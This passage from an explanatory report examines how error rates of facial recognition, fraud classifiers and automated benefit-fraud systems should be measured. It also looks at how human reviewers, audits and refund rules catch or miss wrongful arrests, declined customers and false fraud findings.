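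Suppose second reviewers with the usual error rates re-examined all 125 refusals. They would clear about 32 of the 40 honest applicants, along with 8 or 9 forgers. The bank would count about 40 reversals, which matches the number of wrong refusals only because the honest applicants refused again roughly offset the forgers cleared. Second reviewers would probably clear fewer than 32 of the honest applicants, because one reviewer has already misjudged their documents. The bank would need better evidence, such as the issuing authority's records, to settle disagreements between the first and second reviewers, and it should check some of the cases where they agreed too.

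### Errors per face and errors per alert

An organisation that has counted its errors can still make the number look large or small by choosing what to divide it by. The bank's 40 wrong refusals are 0.4% of all applications but 32% of the 125 refusals.

Police in Western Australia ran a live facial recognition trial from June to October 2026, comparing the faces of passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports 905,117 faces, 209 alerts and 8 incorrect alerts after three months. The police reported an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.8%. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page gives final figures of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts,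 or 0.00065% of faces and 3.1% of alerts.

Both percentages are correct. A passer-by can use the rate per face to estimate how likely the system is to flag them by mistake, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the rate per alert.

The false positive rate per face can be very low even when every alert is wrong. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. That is a false positive rate of about 0.0003%, the same as in the Metropolitan Police figures given earlier, where more than 99% of alerts were true.

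A measured error rate of zero may be only weak evidence that the true rate is low. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* table for the port of Holyhead shows two alerts, both correct, from about 7,500 faces. By the rule of three, these results are compatible with a false alert rate of up to 0.04% of faces, about 60 times the Western Australian rate. With only two alerts, they are also compatible with more than three-quarters of the system's alerts being wrong in the long run.

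The Western Australian figures count the software's errors before officers intervened. The police say that officers check every alert before acting, but the police commissioner, Col Blanch, quoted in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), said that each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation with the person and none to an arrest. If so, comparing the images eliminated none of the nine, and officers discovered the mistakes only by talking to people. By the commissioner's account, the error left after review was therefore nine mistaken stops and no mistaken arrests.

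Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects that the error rate should instead depend on how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted. The conviction rate would measure something else, because a court can acquit someone the software identified correctly.

These figures exclude people on the police list who walked past without triggering an alert. The system immediately deletes the data of everyone it doesn't flag, which protects their privacy but prevents the police from later checking a sample for missed matches. The police could still estimate the miss rate by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the cameras.

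## Identity checks and face searches

When a bank compares an applicant's selfie with a passport photograph to check a claimed identity, it is using one-to-one matching. When police compare a face from CCTV with millions of custody photographs to identify an unknown person, they are using one-to-many matching. Both kinds of system produce similarity scores and leave some cases to a human reviewer, whose job is much harder in a police search.

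### Checking a claimed identity

The invented bank asks applicants for a selfie to catch people who use someone else's genuine passport. Software scores how similar the selfie is to the passport photograph. Automatic passport gates work similarly, as do delivery apps that use selfies to check that couriers haven't lent their account to someone else. If the score is below the threshold, the organisation can reject the person automatically or ask a member of staff to compare the faces.

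The earlier calculations did not include stolen passports. Suppose 20 of the 9,900 genuine documents belong to someone other than the applicant. The software flags 19 of these as mismatches, along with 1% of the 9,880 rightful owners, or 99 people. Reviewers then see 118 flags, of which 16% are correct.

How much the reviewers help depends on how well they match unfamiliar faces. In the Maryland experiment described earlier, volunteers who saw no label from the software accepted 70% of difficult same-person pairs and 19% of different-person pairs. Reviewers with those error rates would accept 69 of the 99 rightful owners, wrongly refuse the other 30, and let in three or four of the 19 impostors. If the bank instead refused everyone the software flagged, it would turn away all 99 rightful owners and all 19 impostors. Trained staff might do better than the volunteers, but the flagged pairs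 may be unusually hard, for instance because the passport photograph is nine years old.

Reviewers can also ask for evidence that the software didn't have, such as a second document or a video call. NIST's current identity-proofing guidelines provide for this through trusted referees. Getting new evidence is probably more useful than having someone look longer at the same two pictures.

Couriers face an additional problem because they are checked repeatedly. If an app wrongly rejects 1% of honest selfies, a courier who takes one on each of 250 working days has a 92% chance of at least one wrong rejection a year. Some couriers will have many more than others, since a poor reference photograph may cause several failures in a row. A reviewer who finds the fifth failure more suspicious than the first may be counting the same fault five times. But repeated failures can also mean that the courier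 has rented out the account, so the reviewer should ask for a new reference photograph or other proof before closing it.

A matching face doesn't prove that the applicant is in front of the camera. Liveness checks are meant to establish this, and fraudsters try to defeat them in two ways. In a presentation attack, the fraudster holds a printed photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera. In an injection attack, software feeds a prepared video, perhaps a deepfake, into the app in place of the camera's picture.

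A reviewer watching a recording of a presentation attack may notice the edge of a screen or an odd reflection. An injected video has no such signs, so the reviewer has to judge whether the face itself is synthetic. Even specialised detectors often fail at this when the generator is new. Data about the device may be more informative, because it can show whether the video came from a physical camera or whether the same phone has already been used to open several accounts. If a bank shows its reviewers only the video and a liveness score, they have to look for injection attacks without this evidence.

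One-to-one checks can't confuse a person with a stranger from a database, as police searches can, but they can make other mistakes. Schools in Detroit use a system that compares visitors' faces with their identity documents. In Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, a spokesperson for the school district argues that visitors can't be falsely identified because the system doesn't use a national database. The system could still reject a visitor who shows their own genuine document, or accept one who has borrowed a lookalike's.

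### Why a search returns lookalikes

British officers who want to identify someone in a picture send it to a trained operator, according to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The operator verifies any match from the Police National Database before passing it to the investigating officer, as POST describes. The officer should then look for other evidence.

Because the software ranks photographs by similarity, the top candidate in a search for someone who isn't in the database is the stranger who looks most like them to the algorithm. A threshold removes weak candidates, but a larger database contains more strong ones. Let $q$ be the probability that two strangers' photographs score above the threshold, and $N$ the number of photographs in the database. If the comparisons are independent, then for someone who isn't in the database

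$$\text{expected number of lookalikes} = Nq \qquad\qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nq}$$

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 27 of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the collection of about 180,000 images returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8. That implies a false match rate per comparison, $q$, of about 1 in 6.6 million. A bank that compares each selfie with one passport would almost never accept a random stranger at that rate, although real impostors may choose a passport whose owner resembles them. At the same rate, a search of the roughly 19 million photographs in the Police National Database would return almost three lookalikes on average, and 94% of searches for absent people would return at least one.

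The true figure is probably lower, since only 56% of police searches produced a possible match before the temporary rise in the threshold. Blurred pictures may score lower than the laboratory's good ones, and the database may hold several photographs of the same person, and so fewer strangers than photographs. But the calculation shows why a threshold that works well in a small collection can work badly in a large one.

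FACESNXT, a database that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida runs for 221 agencies, has about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The British government has also consulted on letting police search passport and driving licence photographs, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Police could then identify people they have never arrested, but each search would also include millions more people unconnected to the case.

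How far an investigator can trust a candidate also depends on how often the person sought is in the database. Suppose they are there in 30% of searches. With the laboratory's results at 0.8, about 94% of the searches that return anyone would include the right person. If a larger database returned someone for half of the searches for absent people, this share would fall to 46%, even though the candidate's similarity score could be the same in both cases.

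The order in which police search their databases can affect this share. Metropolitan Police staff told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that they search the national database only when the force's own system finds no match, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. This avoids unnecessary searches, but it also removes many people who are easy to find, so the remaining searches may include a larger share of people who are in neither database.

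The software selects the lookalikes from millions of faces because they resemble the person in the picture, and the operator has to reject them by eye. An operator who accepted 19% of different-person pairs, as the Maryland volunteers did, would accept at least one lookalike in 47% of searches that returned three. Trained operators may well do better.

Poor pictures make the job harder. British officers had uploaded blurred photographs and frames containing several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which summarizes the Guardian's coverage of the November 2026 inspection. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that a city watchdog found the police department's software included image-editing tools, such as a paintbrush, that department policy didn't allow.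 Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited pictures extensively. If an investigator paints in part of a face, the score partly measures how well the candidate matches the investigator's guess.

### How a line-up can contaminate the check

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, then learned it was stolen. Investigators at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match", according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work at the time of the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the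 charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The similarity score of 85%, which Biometric Update describes as 85% accuracy, doesn't mean there was only a 15% chance of having the wrong man. To estimate that chance, investigators would have needed to know how many other people in the database scored about as high and how likely the seller was to be in it.

The only other investigative step that Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and the witness's brother. A line-up built around a face search result is not an independent check on that result, even though the witness saw the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, explains why in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest. If the search returns an innocent candidate, that person will resemble the culprit, because the software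 selects for resemblance. The police then add "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent, which they choose for their resemblance to the candidate rather than to the culprit. The candidate may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does, so an honest witness is likely to pick them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a line-up contains six photographs and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. When the culprit isn't in the line-up, they pick someone half the time. If a tip-off led the police to an innocent man, he should stand out no more than the other five people, so witnesses would pick him about 8% of the time. A witness is then 7.2 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, a pick raises it to 88%.

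Now suppose the police found an innocent man through a face search, and witnesses pick him 40% of the time because he looks like the culprit. They are only 1.5 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so a pick raises a 50% chance of guilt to just 60%. An investigator who thinks the line-up is independent of the face search will put the figure at 88%. Asking a second witness doesn't solve this, because the same resemblance could mislead both.

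Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as Richardson's time cards or a person's height, is much more useful. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in New York in April 2025, after police used facial recognition to investigate a case of public lewdness. Williams says he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6.

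### Arrests in Florida and the police's replies

The ACLU's lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, whom Jacksonville Beach police arrested in August 2024 over an attempt to lure a child at a McDonald's. He lived and worked 300 miles away. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition software, which flagged Dillon. Pinellas County ran the database that the sheriff's office uses. When agencies divide the work this way, each can easily assume that another has checked the result.

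The police agencies don't defend arrests based on a search alone. The Pinellas sheriff's office says results are never "matches" and someone must investigate independently, and it describes failures to do so as "a people problem". Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of the Dillon case that he would probably throw anyone out of his office who brought him only a facial recognition hit as grounds for an arrest. His office also says it is wrong to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest.

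The sheriff's office may have had other evidence it hasn't made public. It may also have treated the line-up as the additional evidence the sheriff requires. In that case, its investigators could have followed the rule and still arrested someone whose only connection to the crime was his appearance. A rule that requires corroboration therefore needs a definition of what qualifies as corroboration.

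Biometric Update also describes a Jacksonville arrest in which the software seems to have made no mistake. A man who thought he was arranging to meet a 13-year-old girl sent an undercover officer two photographs he had copied from a stranger's Facebook page. Police searched for the face, found a supermarket assistant manager and arrested him, reportedly without other evidence. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children. Because the photographs do seem to have been of him, a more accurate algorithm would have led police to the same innocent person, and somebody needed to check who controlled the dating account.

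As of June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of bad facial recognition results. Other counts may differ because they cover different dates or define wrongful arrest differently. The supermarket manager's case, for example, became public about three months later, and a count of only false matches might leave it out.

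The count also can't be turned into an error rate, because it includes only cases that became public and nobody knows how many searches American police have made. New York's main facial recognition unit alone carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. Even if wrongful arrests are rare per search, a single one can do serious harm, as Richardson's 86 days in jail show.

### What inspectors found in Britain

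HMICFRS, the policing inspectorate for England and Wales, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published its findings in November. Some investigators didn't know that a search result is intelligence, not evidence, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In a few cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectorate says in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that experience made a difference, and that some newer investigators didn't understand that they must corroborate a possible match. Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search.

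The Home Office published a survey alongside the inspection, answered by 779 users of the Police National Database, or 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this.

With 779 answers, the sampling error is about three percentage points, but the low response rate could cause a much larger error. If officers interested in the technology were more likely to respond, the true level of confusion is higher. The survey also covered people who use the database, and investigators who only receive the results may know less, because most of the existing guidance and training is for the database's operators.

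Audits should reveal whether officers corroborate matches, but many forces don't carry them out properly. Each force has to examine 1% of its facial recognition records. LBC gives the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures, which add up to 43 forces:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
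| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces demonstrably did what the rule requires. Even full compliance might reveal little about the error rate. A force that makes 25,000 searches a year would audit 1% of them, or 250 records, and if it found no errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit for its error rate at about 1.2%. A force that makes 1,000 searches would audit 10, and finding no errors would still be compatible with errors in about a quarter of its records. British police make more than 300,000 searches a year. If one in 1,000 led officers to act against the wrong person, about 300 people would be affected, but auditors who checked a random 1% of records would expect to see only about three of them.

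The data regulator, the ICO, also found weaknesses in supervision when it audited five forces. It made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It asked for clearer senior accountability, better training and records, and checks on accuracy and bias. In separate findings on the Metropolitan Police, the ICO made 18 recommendations about searches of stored photographs and labelled three of them urgent. It still gave the force an overall rating of "reasonable" assurance, and said the force had suitable policies and regularly assessed the technology.

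Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Weak records make it hard to say how often British searches lead to wrongful arrests. In late 2025, police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said they had no evidence that the bias in the national database's algorithm had harmed anyone, which they thought was "more by luck than design". Big Brother Watch has since named Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, as someone wrongly arrested, and it mentions a London roofer who was taken to court. The group warns that forces don't always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any documented reason. The person would also struggle to find out that a face search had caused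 the arrest.

Amanda Blakeman replied for the police chiefs that forces are already working on better training, supervision and monitoring, and that facial recognition provides "investigative leads, not evidence". The inspectorate made 16 recommendations with deadlines in 2027, including mandatory training. The government promises legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

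### Benefits, and Detroit's corroboration rule

Police value these searches mainly for their speed. According to a South Wales Police study cited in the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), identifications that took around fourteen days without facial recognition typically take minutes with it. The factsheet also describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police arrested him within 48 hours with the help of facial recognition, and a court jailed him for life. An updated version of the factsheet adds the case of a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a search identified him. HMICFRS also sees a privacy benefit, since police have less need to publish people's pictures in media appeals.

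These cases show that searches can help to solve serious crimes, but not how often they do, because the Home Office chose cases that had succeeded. The South Wales comparison measures how quickly police identified people, not how often they were right. According to Biometric Update, inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that facial recognition had improved their performance. In *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025), the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, classes one force's use of the searches against theft as "untested".

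A force could keep much of the benefit while requiring more checks between a search and an arrest. New York's police department requires a second examiner and a supervisor to review candidates before investigators receive them. But the city's watchdog found that about 33% of the searches by the department's Intelligence Division in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. It also found that the written rules were ambiguous and that some units hadn't documented reviews by a second examiner. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the examiners skipped the reviews or did them without recording them. The department says it has since moved search requests into a central case management system.

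Detroit's police may use facial recognition only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, and a match can't be the sole basis for an arrest. Three Black people sued the city after its police arrested them following false matches. Robert Williams and Michael Oliver were misidentified in 2019. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant in 2023 when police held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. A settlement in 2024 led the department to change its policy and procedures again.

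Searches fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. All nine requests in 2025 concerned Black males, and only one search produced a lead. Victoria Camille, a member of the board that oversees the department, welcomed the decline and said the technology should be a last resort.

Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, so the decline probably protects people however good each review is. But Detroit had only one lead in 2025, which is little evidence of how well its officers corroborate matches. The search figures also don't show how many offenders the police might have found if they had searched more often.

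## Fraud alerts in payments and public benefits

Police can take days to corroborate a face match before they act, but an online shop has to accept or refuse an order within minutes. Benefits agencies usually have more time than either. Michigan's benefits agency still let a computer program issue fraud findings against tens of thousands of people, and later withdrew most of the findings.

### A payment in the review queue

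*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer reviews orders for fraud. A classifier gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. In late 2019, the system automatically approved the 82.1% of orders that scored below 500 and declined the 3.2% that scored above 617. Analysts reviewed the orders in between, plus some that the retailer's other rules had selected.

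The analyst sees the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the device's location and type, and the card's history. They can approve the order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who does more research or contacts the customer. Escalation is much more likely to produce the right answer, but the researchers count it as taking an extra ten minutes.

If the retailer approves a fraudulent order, the cardholder disputes the charge, and the retailer loses the goods and pays a surcharge. If it declines an honest one, the customer may pay another way or go elsewhere. After consulting the analysts, the researchers put the loss at 3 times the order's value for an approved fraud and 0.8 times for a declined honest order. By the threshold formula given earlier, declining is cheaper when the chance of fraud is above 0.8/3.8, or 21%. The 0.8 covers only the retailer's lost business, not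 the trouble a refusal causes the customer.

Out of 10,000 orders, about 1,470 would fall in the review band, five times as many as in the invented bank's queue. Only 15% would be fraudulent, compared with 32% of the bank's flags. At an average of 79 seconds each, the reviews would take 32 hours of staff time. Reducing the average to 51 seconds would save 11 hours, which is why the company judges its analysts on speed as well as correctness.

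### Whether the score helped the analysts

Two experiments tested how showing analysts the score affects these decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional analysts real orders from the review band, first without the score, then with it, and then with both the score and an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and different orders for each.

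| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. In 2021, half the orders were fraudulent, so 51% accuracy is no better than guessing at random. Analysts also agreed with one another less often when they saw the score (63%, compared with 77% without it), though these figures are based on only about 25 shared orders in each condition.

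The 2022 experiment was closer to the real job because it kept the true fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate. At the rates it measured, analysts reviewing 1,000 orders would wrongly decline 159 honest customers without the score and 102 with it. They would catch about 73 of the 150 frauds either way. The money saved was too small to be statistically significant, because a wrongly declined order costs the retailer much less than a missed fraud.

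Much of the time saved came from escalating fewer orders. Analysts escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it. At ten minutes per escalation, that difference would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order, so the analysts' own reading may have been only six seconds faster. Fewer escalations also mean fewer customers get a call before the retailer refuses their orders.

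Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the experiments disagree partly because their fraud rates differed. Analysts used to fraud being rare will approve too many orders in a sample that is half fraud, and in 2021 they classed about 77% of orders as legitimate. The fraud rate can't be the whole explanation, because the 2021 sample was half fraud both with and without the score, and analysts still caught fewer frauds with it (25% instead of 36%). Chance may have played a large part, since each of those conditions had only 200 orders. In both experiments, analysts also worked without the score first, so practice could explain some of the gain in speed.

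Accuracy is a poor guide here, as it was at the invented bank. Approving every order in the 2022 experiment would have beaten the analysts' accuracy, at 85%. But it would have lost the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue, if fraudulent and honest orders were worth the same on average. The analysts lost about 9% when they had the score.

Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. In 2022 the explanations slowed the analysts down without measurably improving their decisions, although the analysts felt more confident. The researchers then tried explanations made of random features, and others made of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the order's time stamp. Analysts noticed that these were worse and said they were less confident, but their decisions were about as good as before.

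The explanations may have led analysts to miss more fraud. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38–41% with a genuine explanation. The difference wasn't significant, but 500 orders contain only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. The explanations were ranked lists of features, and a written summary of the case might work better or worse.

### Sharing alerts among analysts

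Three analysts are too few to show how a company should divide alerts among a team. *FiFAR* therefore supplies decisions from 50 simulated analysts who have different biases and rely on different features of each application. It also sets limits on how many cases each analyst can take, and tests methods of assigning cases in 300 scenarios that vary conditions such as these limits.

In the related experiments by Alves and colleagues, a separate model first decides which applications become alerts. They trained it on three months of data, then used the fourth month to set its false positive rate at 5% or 15%. At the invented bank, those rates would produce 495 or 1,485 false alerts. Ten analysts with time for 60 cases each could handle every alert at the lower rate. At the higher rate, nearly a thousand would have to wait or go without review, even if learning to defer improved how the bank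 assigned the rest.

Simulated analysts make the kinds of mistake their designers built in. A method that learns those patterns may work less well with real analysts who get tired or start copying the score. A company that trains such a method on its own analysts can learn only from their judgements on cases that became alerts.

### How mistakes become training data

Fraud models need regular retraining, and analysts' decisions are a convenient source of labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviewed orders, analysts who see the score decline 176, of which 74 are fraudulent and 102 honest. They also approve 76 fraudulent orders, which the retailer learns about when cardholders dispute the charges.

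If the retailer labels every declined or disputed order as fraud, it will have 252 fraud labels, and 102 of them (40%) will be on orders from honest customers. The retailer can learn from disputes that it approved a fraudulent order, but not that it declined an honest one, because nobody disputes a charge that never went through. This is the selective-labels problem described earlier.

A model retrained on these labels would learn to give higher scores to people who resemble the 102. Some of them would then score above 617, where the system declines orders without analyst review, so it would repeat the analysts' mistakes automatically. The model would still look accurate when the retailer tested it against the same labels. Analysts who follow the score make this worse, because their labels partly repeat the previous model's scores.

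The retailer could avoid some of this by leaving out declined orders unless someone has confirmed the fraud, for instance by reaching the cardholder. It could also approve a small random sample of low-value orders that it would normally decline, and wait to see how many cardholders complain.

### Michigan's fraud findings

To call an overpayment fraud, a benefits agency must establish both that the payment was wrong and that the recipient meant to deceive, and records of wages and benefits rarely show intent.

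Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud and assess penalties. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, deciding cases from as far back as 2007. After a public outcry the state reviewed the findings that people hadn't appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases that an investigator had handled:

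| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures can't establish whether investigators halved the error rate, because the agency didn't send them cases at random. The figures also cover only people who ended up with a fraud penalty, so they leave out anyone an investigator cleared. If 85% of the cases sent to investigators were wrong, and they upheld every correct one, they must have cleared about 86% of the wrong ones to end up with an error rate of 44%. If only 44% were wrong to begin with, they may have cleared none. Even after investigators were involved, 44% of the findings, or nearly 10,000, were wrong.

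Wage averaging may explain why so many wrong findings got past the staff. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5%, according to its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the original finding came from averaging someone's wages over a whole quarter. A person who earned $5,200 in four weeks, lost their job and claimed benefits for the other nine would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the weeks they claimed for.

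The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who accepted it would have confirmed the program's mistake, however carefully they read the file. Evidence from outside the file was more useful, and another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. The value of such contact still depends on what staff ask. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that staff had already contacted the claimant when they first handled these cases.

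People whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The agency says that in most reversals across the whole review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers were often reluctant to do this, so some of these findings may have been unproven rather than wrong. The agency was also reviewing its own conduct. Still, it had no right to impose a fraud penalty without evidence of fraud, and it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

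A higher error rate of 93% is better known. It comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings (Associated Press, 2017). The agency's director still cited it when describing the system's replacement (Dale, 2023). The 85% rate covers more cases and is the better estimate for automated findings as a whole.

Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, and so revealed only a small part of the problem, partly because many people didn't get a fair chance to appeal. State auditors found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

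### Refunds without blame

In Michigan, people got their money back only after the agency reviewed their cases again. British rules on payment scams specify in advance who pays, so nobody has to establish whether a classifier or an analyst made a mistake.

The rules cover authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own account. This fraud is hard for a review team to stop. An analyst who suspects a stolen card can phone the cardholder to check, but a scam victim will usually say the payment is genuine because they believe it is.

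Since October 2024, the bank that sent the money has had to refund an eligible victim, normally within five business days, and the bank that received it pays half. The sending bank may deduct up to £100. If it deducts the full £100 from a £5,000 loss, the victim gets back £4,900 and each bank pays £2,450. The banks owe this whether an analyst cleared the payment or the software never flagged it. A bank can refuse a refund to a customer who didn't take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

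The cover has large gaps. The maximum refund is £85,000, reduced from a proposed £415,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *UK banks pay GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims*. The rules also exclude international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

Making the receiving bank pay half of scam victims' losses gives it a reason to check its own customers more carefully. At the invented bank, reviewers and software together let in 14 or 15 forgers. If one of them collects 5,000 from scam victims, the bank's share would be 2,500, which raises the cost of an accepted forgery from 2,000 to 4,500. The probability of forgery above which the bank should refuse an applicant then falls from 2.4% to 1.1% if a wrong refusal costs 50, or from 33% to 18% if it costs 1,000. The bank would keep out more forgers but also turn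 away more honest applicants.

### What the refund rules achieved

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator that made the rules, estimates that scam losses in the rules' first year were 21% below their 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. The firms with the most fraud beforehand saw the largest falls, as one would expect if the rules were responsible. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group.

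Refunds to victims also rose, from 54% to 65% of all scam losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure, 88%, because it counts only claims that banks judged eligible.

The rules cost banks and payment firms an extra £44–56 million a year, mostly for preventing fraud, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. That estimate changes to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain after adding a likely reduction in scams that victims haven't yet reported and subtracting the whole increase in international scams. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is positive, since fraud would probably have grown without the rules.

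Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, seem to contradict the evaluation. They show APP losses rising 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*. UK Finance dates a scam from when the bank closes the claim, while the evaluators date it from when the money left the account. Victims of investment scams may take a long time to complain, so many claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rules began.

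That explanation may become less convincing as the old claims clear. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier. The evaluation covers only scams from the first year of the rules, so it can't show whether the reduction lasted.

Guaranteed refunds could also make people careless, though the regulator sees no sign of this. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but that figure depends as much on the banks as on their customers. One firm rejected over a quarter of its cases on this ground, and others rejected none. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so most had no reason to change their behaviour.

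Differences of this kind affect how much victims receive. Firms refunded between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses, although some of that gap comes from how they recorded claims and how many scams fell outside the rules. Even if a rule avoids disputes about the reviewer's mistakes, many disputes about the victim's mistakes can remain.

Banks object to paying for crimes that start elsewhere, and they want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports UK Finance's claim that two-thirds of authorised push payment (APP) scams begin on technology platforms. The reasoning that made receiving banks liable also supports the banks' demand, at least where a platform could have removed the fraudulent advertisement or account.

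### The customer whose payment is blocked

The refund rules don't compensate a customer whose honest payment the bank stops, even if they lose a flat because the bank held their deposit for three days. The customer may be able to complain or use their data-protection rights. Because the rules raise only the cost of missed fraud, they also give banks a reason to stop more honest payments.

Frontier Economics found more friction, mainly for cryptocurrency and international payments, suspected money-laundering accounts and potentially vulnerable customers. It found little evidence of serious harm and noted that the use of fast bank transfers kept growing. But total use could grow even if banks wrongly blocked thousands of people, and Frontier Economics had no robust data to estimate the financial cost of the harm. A bank could estimate it by recording how many held payments it later released,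 how long the customers waited and what they lost in the meantime.

### Who answers for the model inside the bank

Refund rules determine which company pays, but not who inside it should have noticed that the model was failing. US regulators address this in guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that the new guidance applies to conventional AI models but not to generative or agentic ones. It should therefore cover an ordinary fraud classifier.

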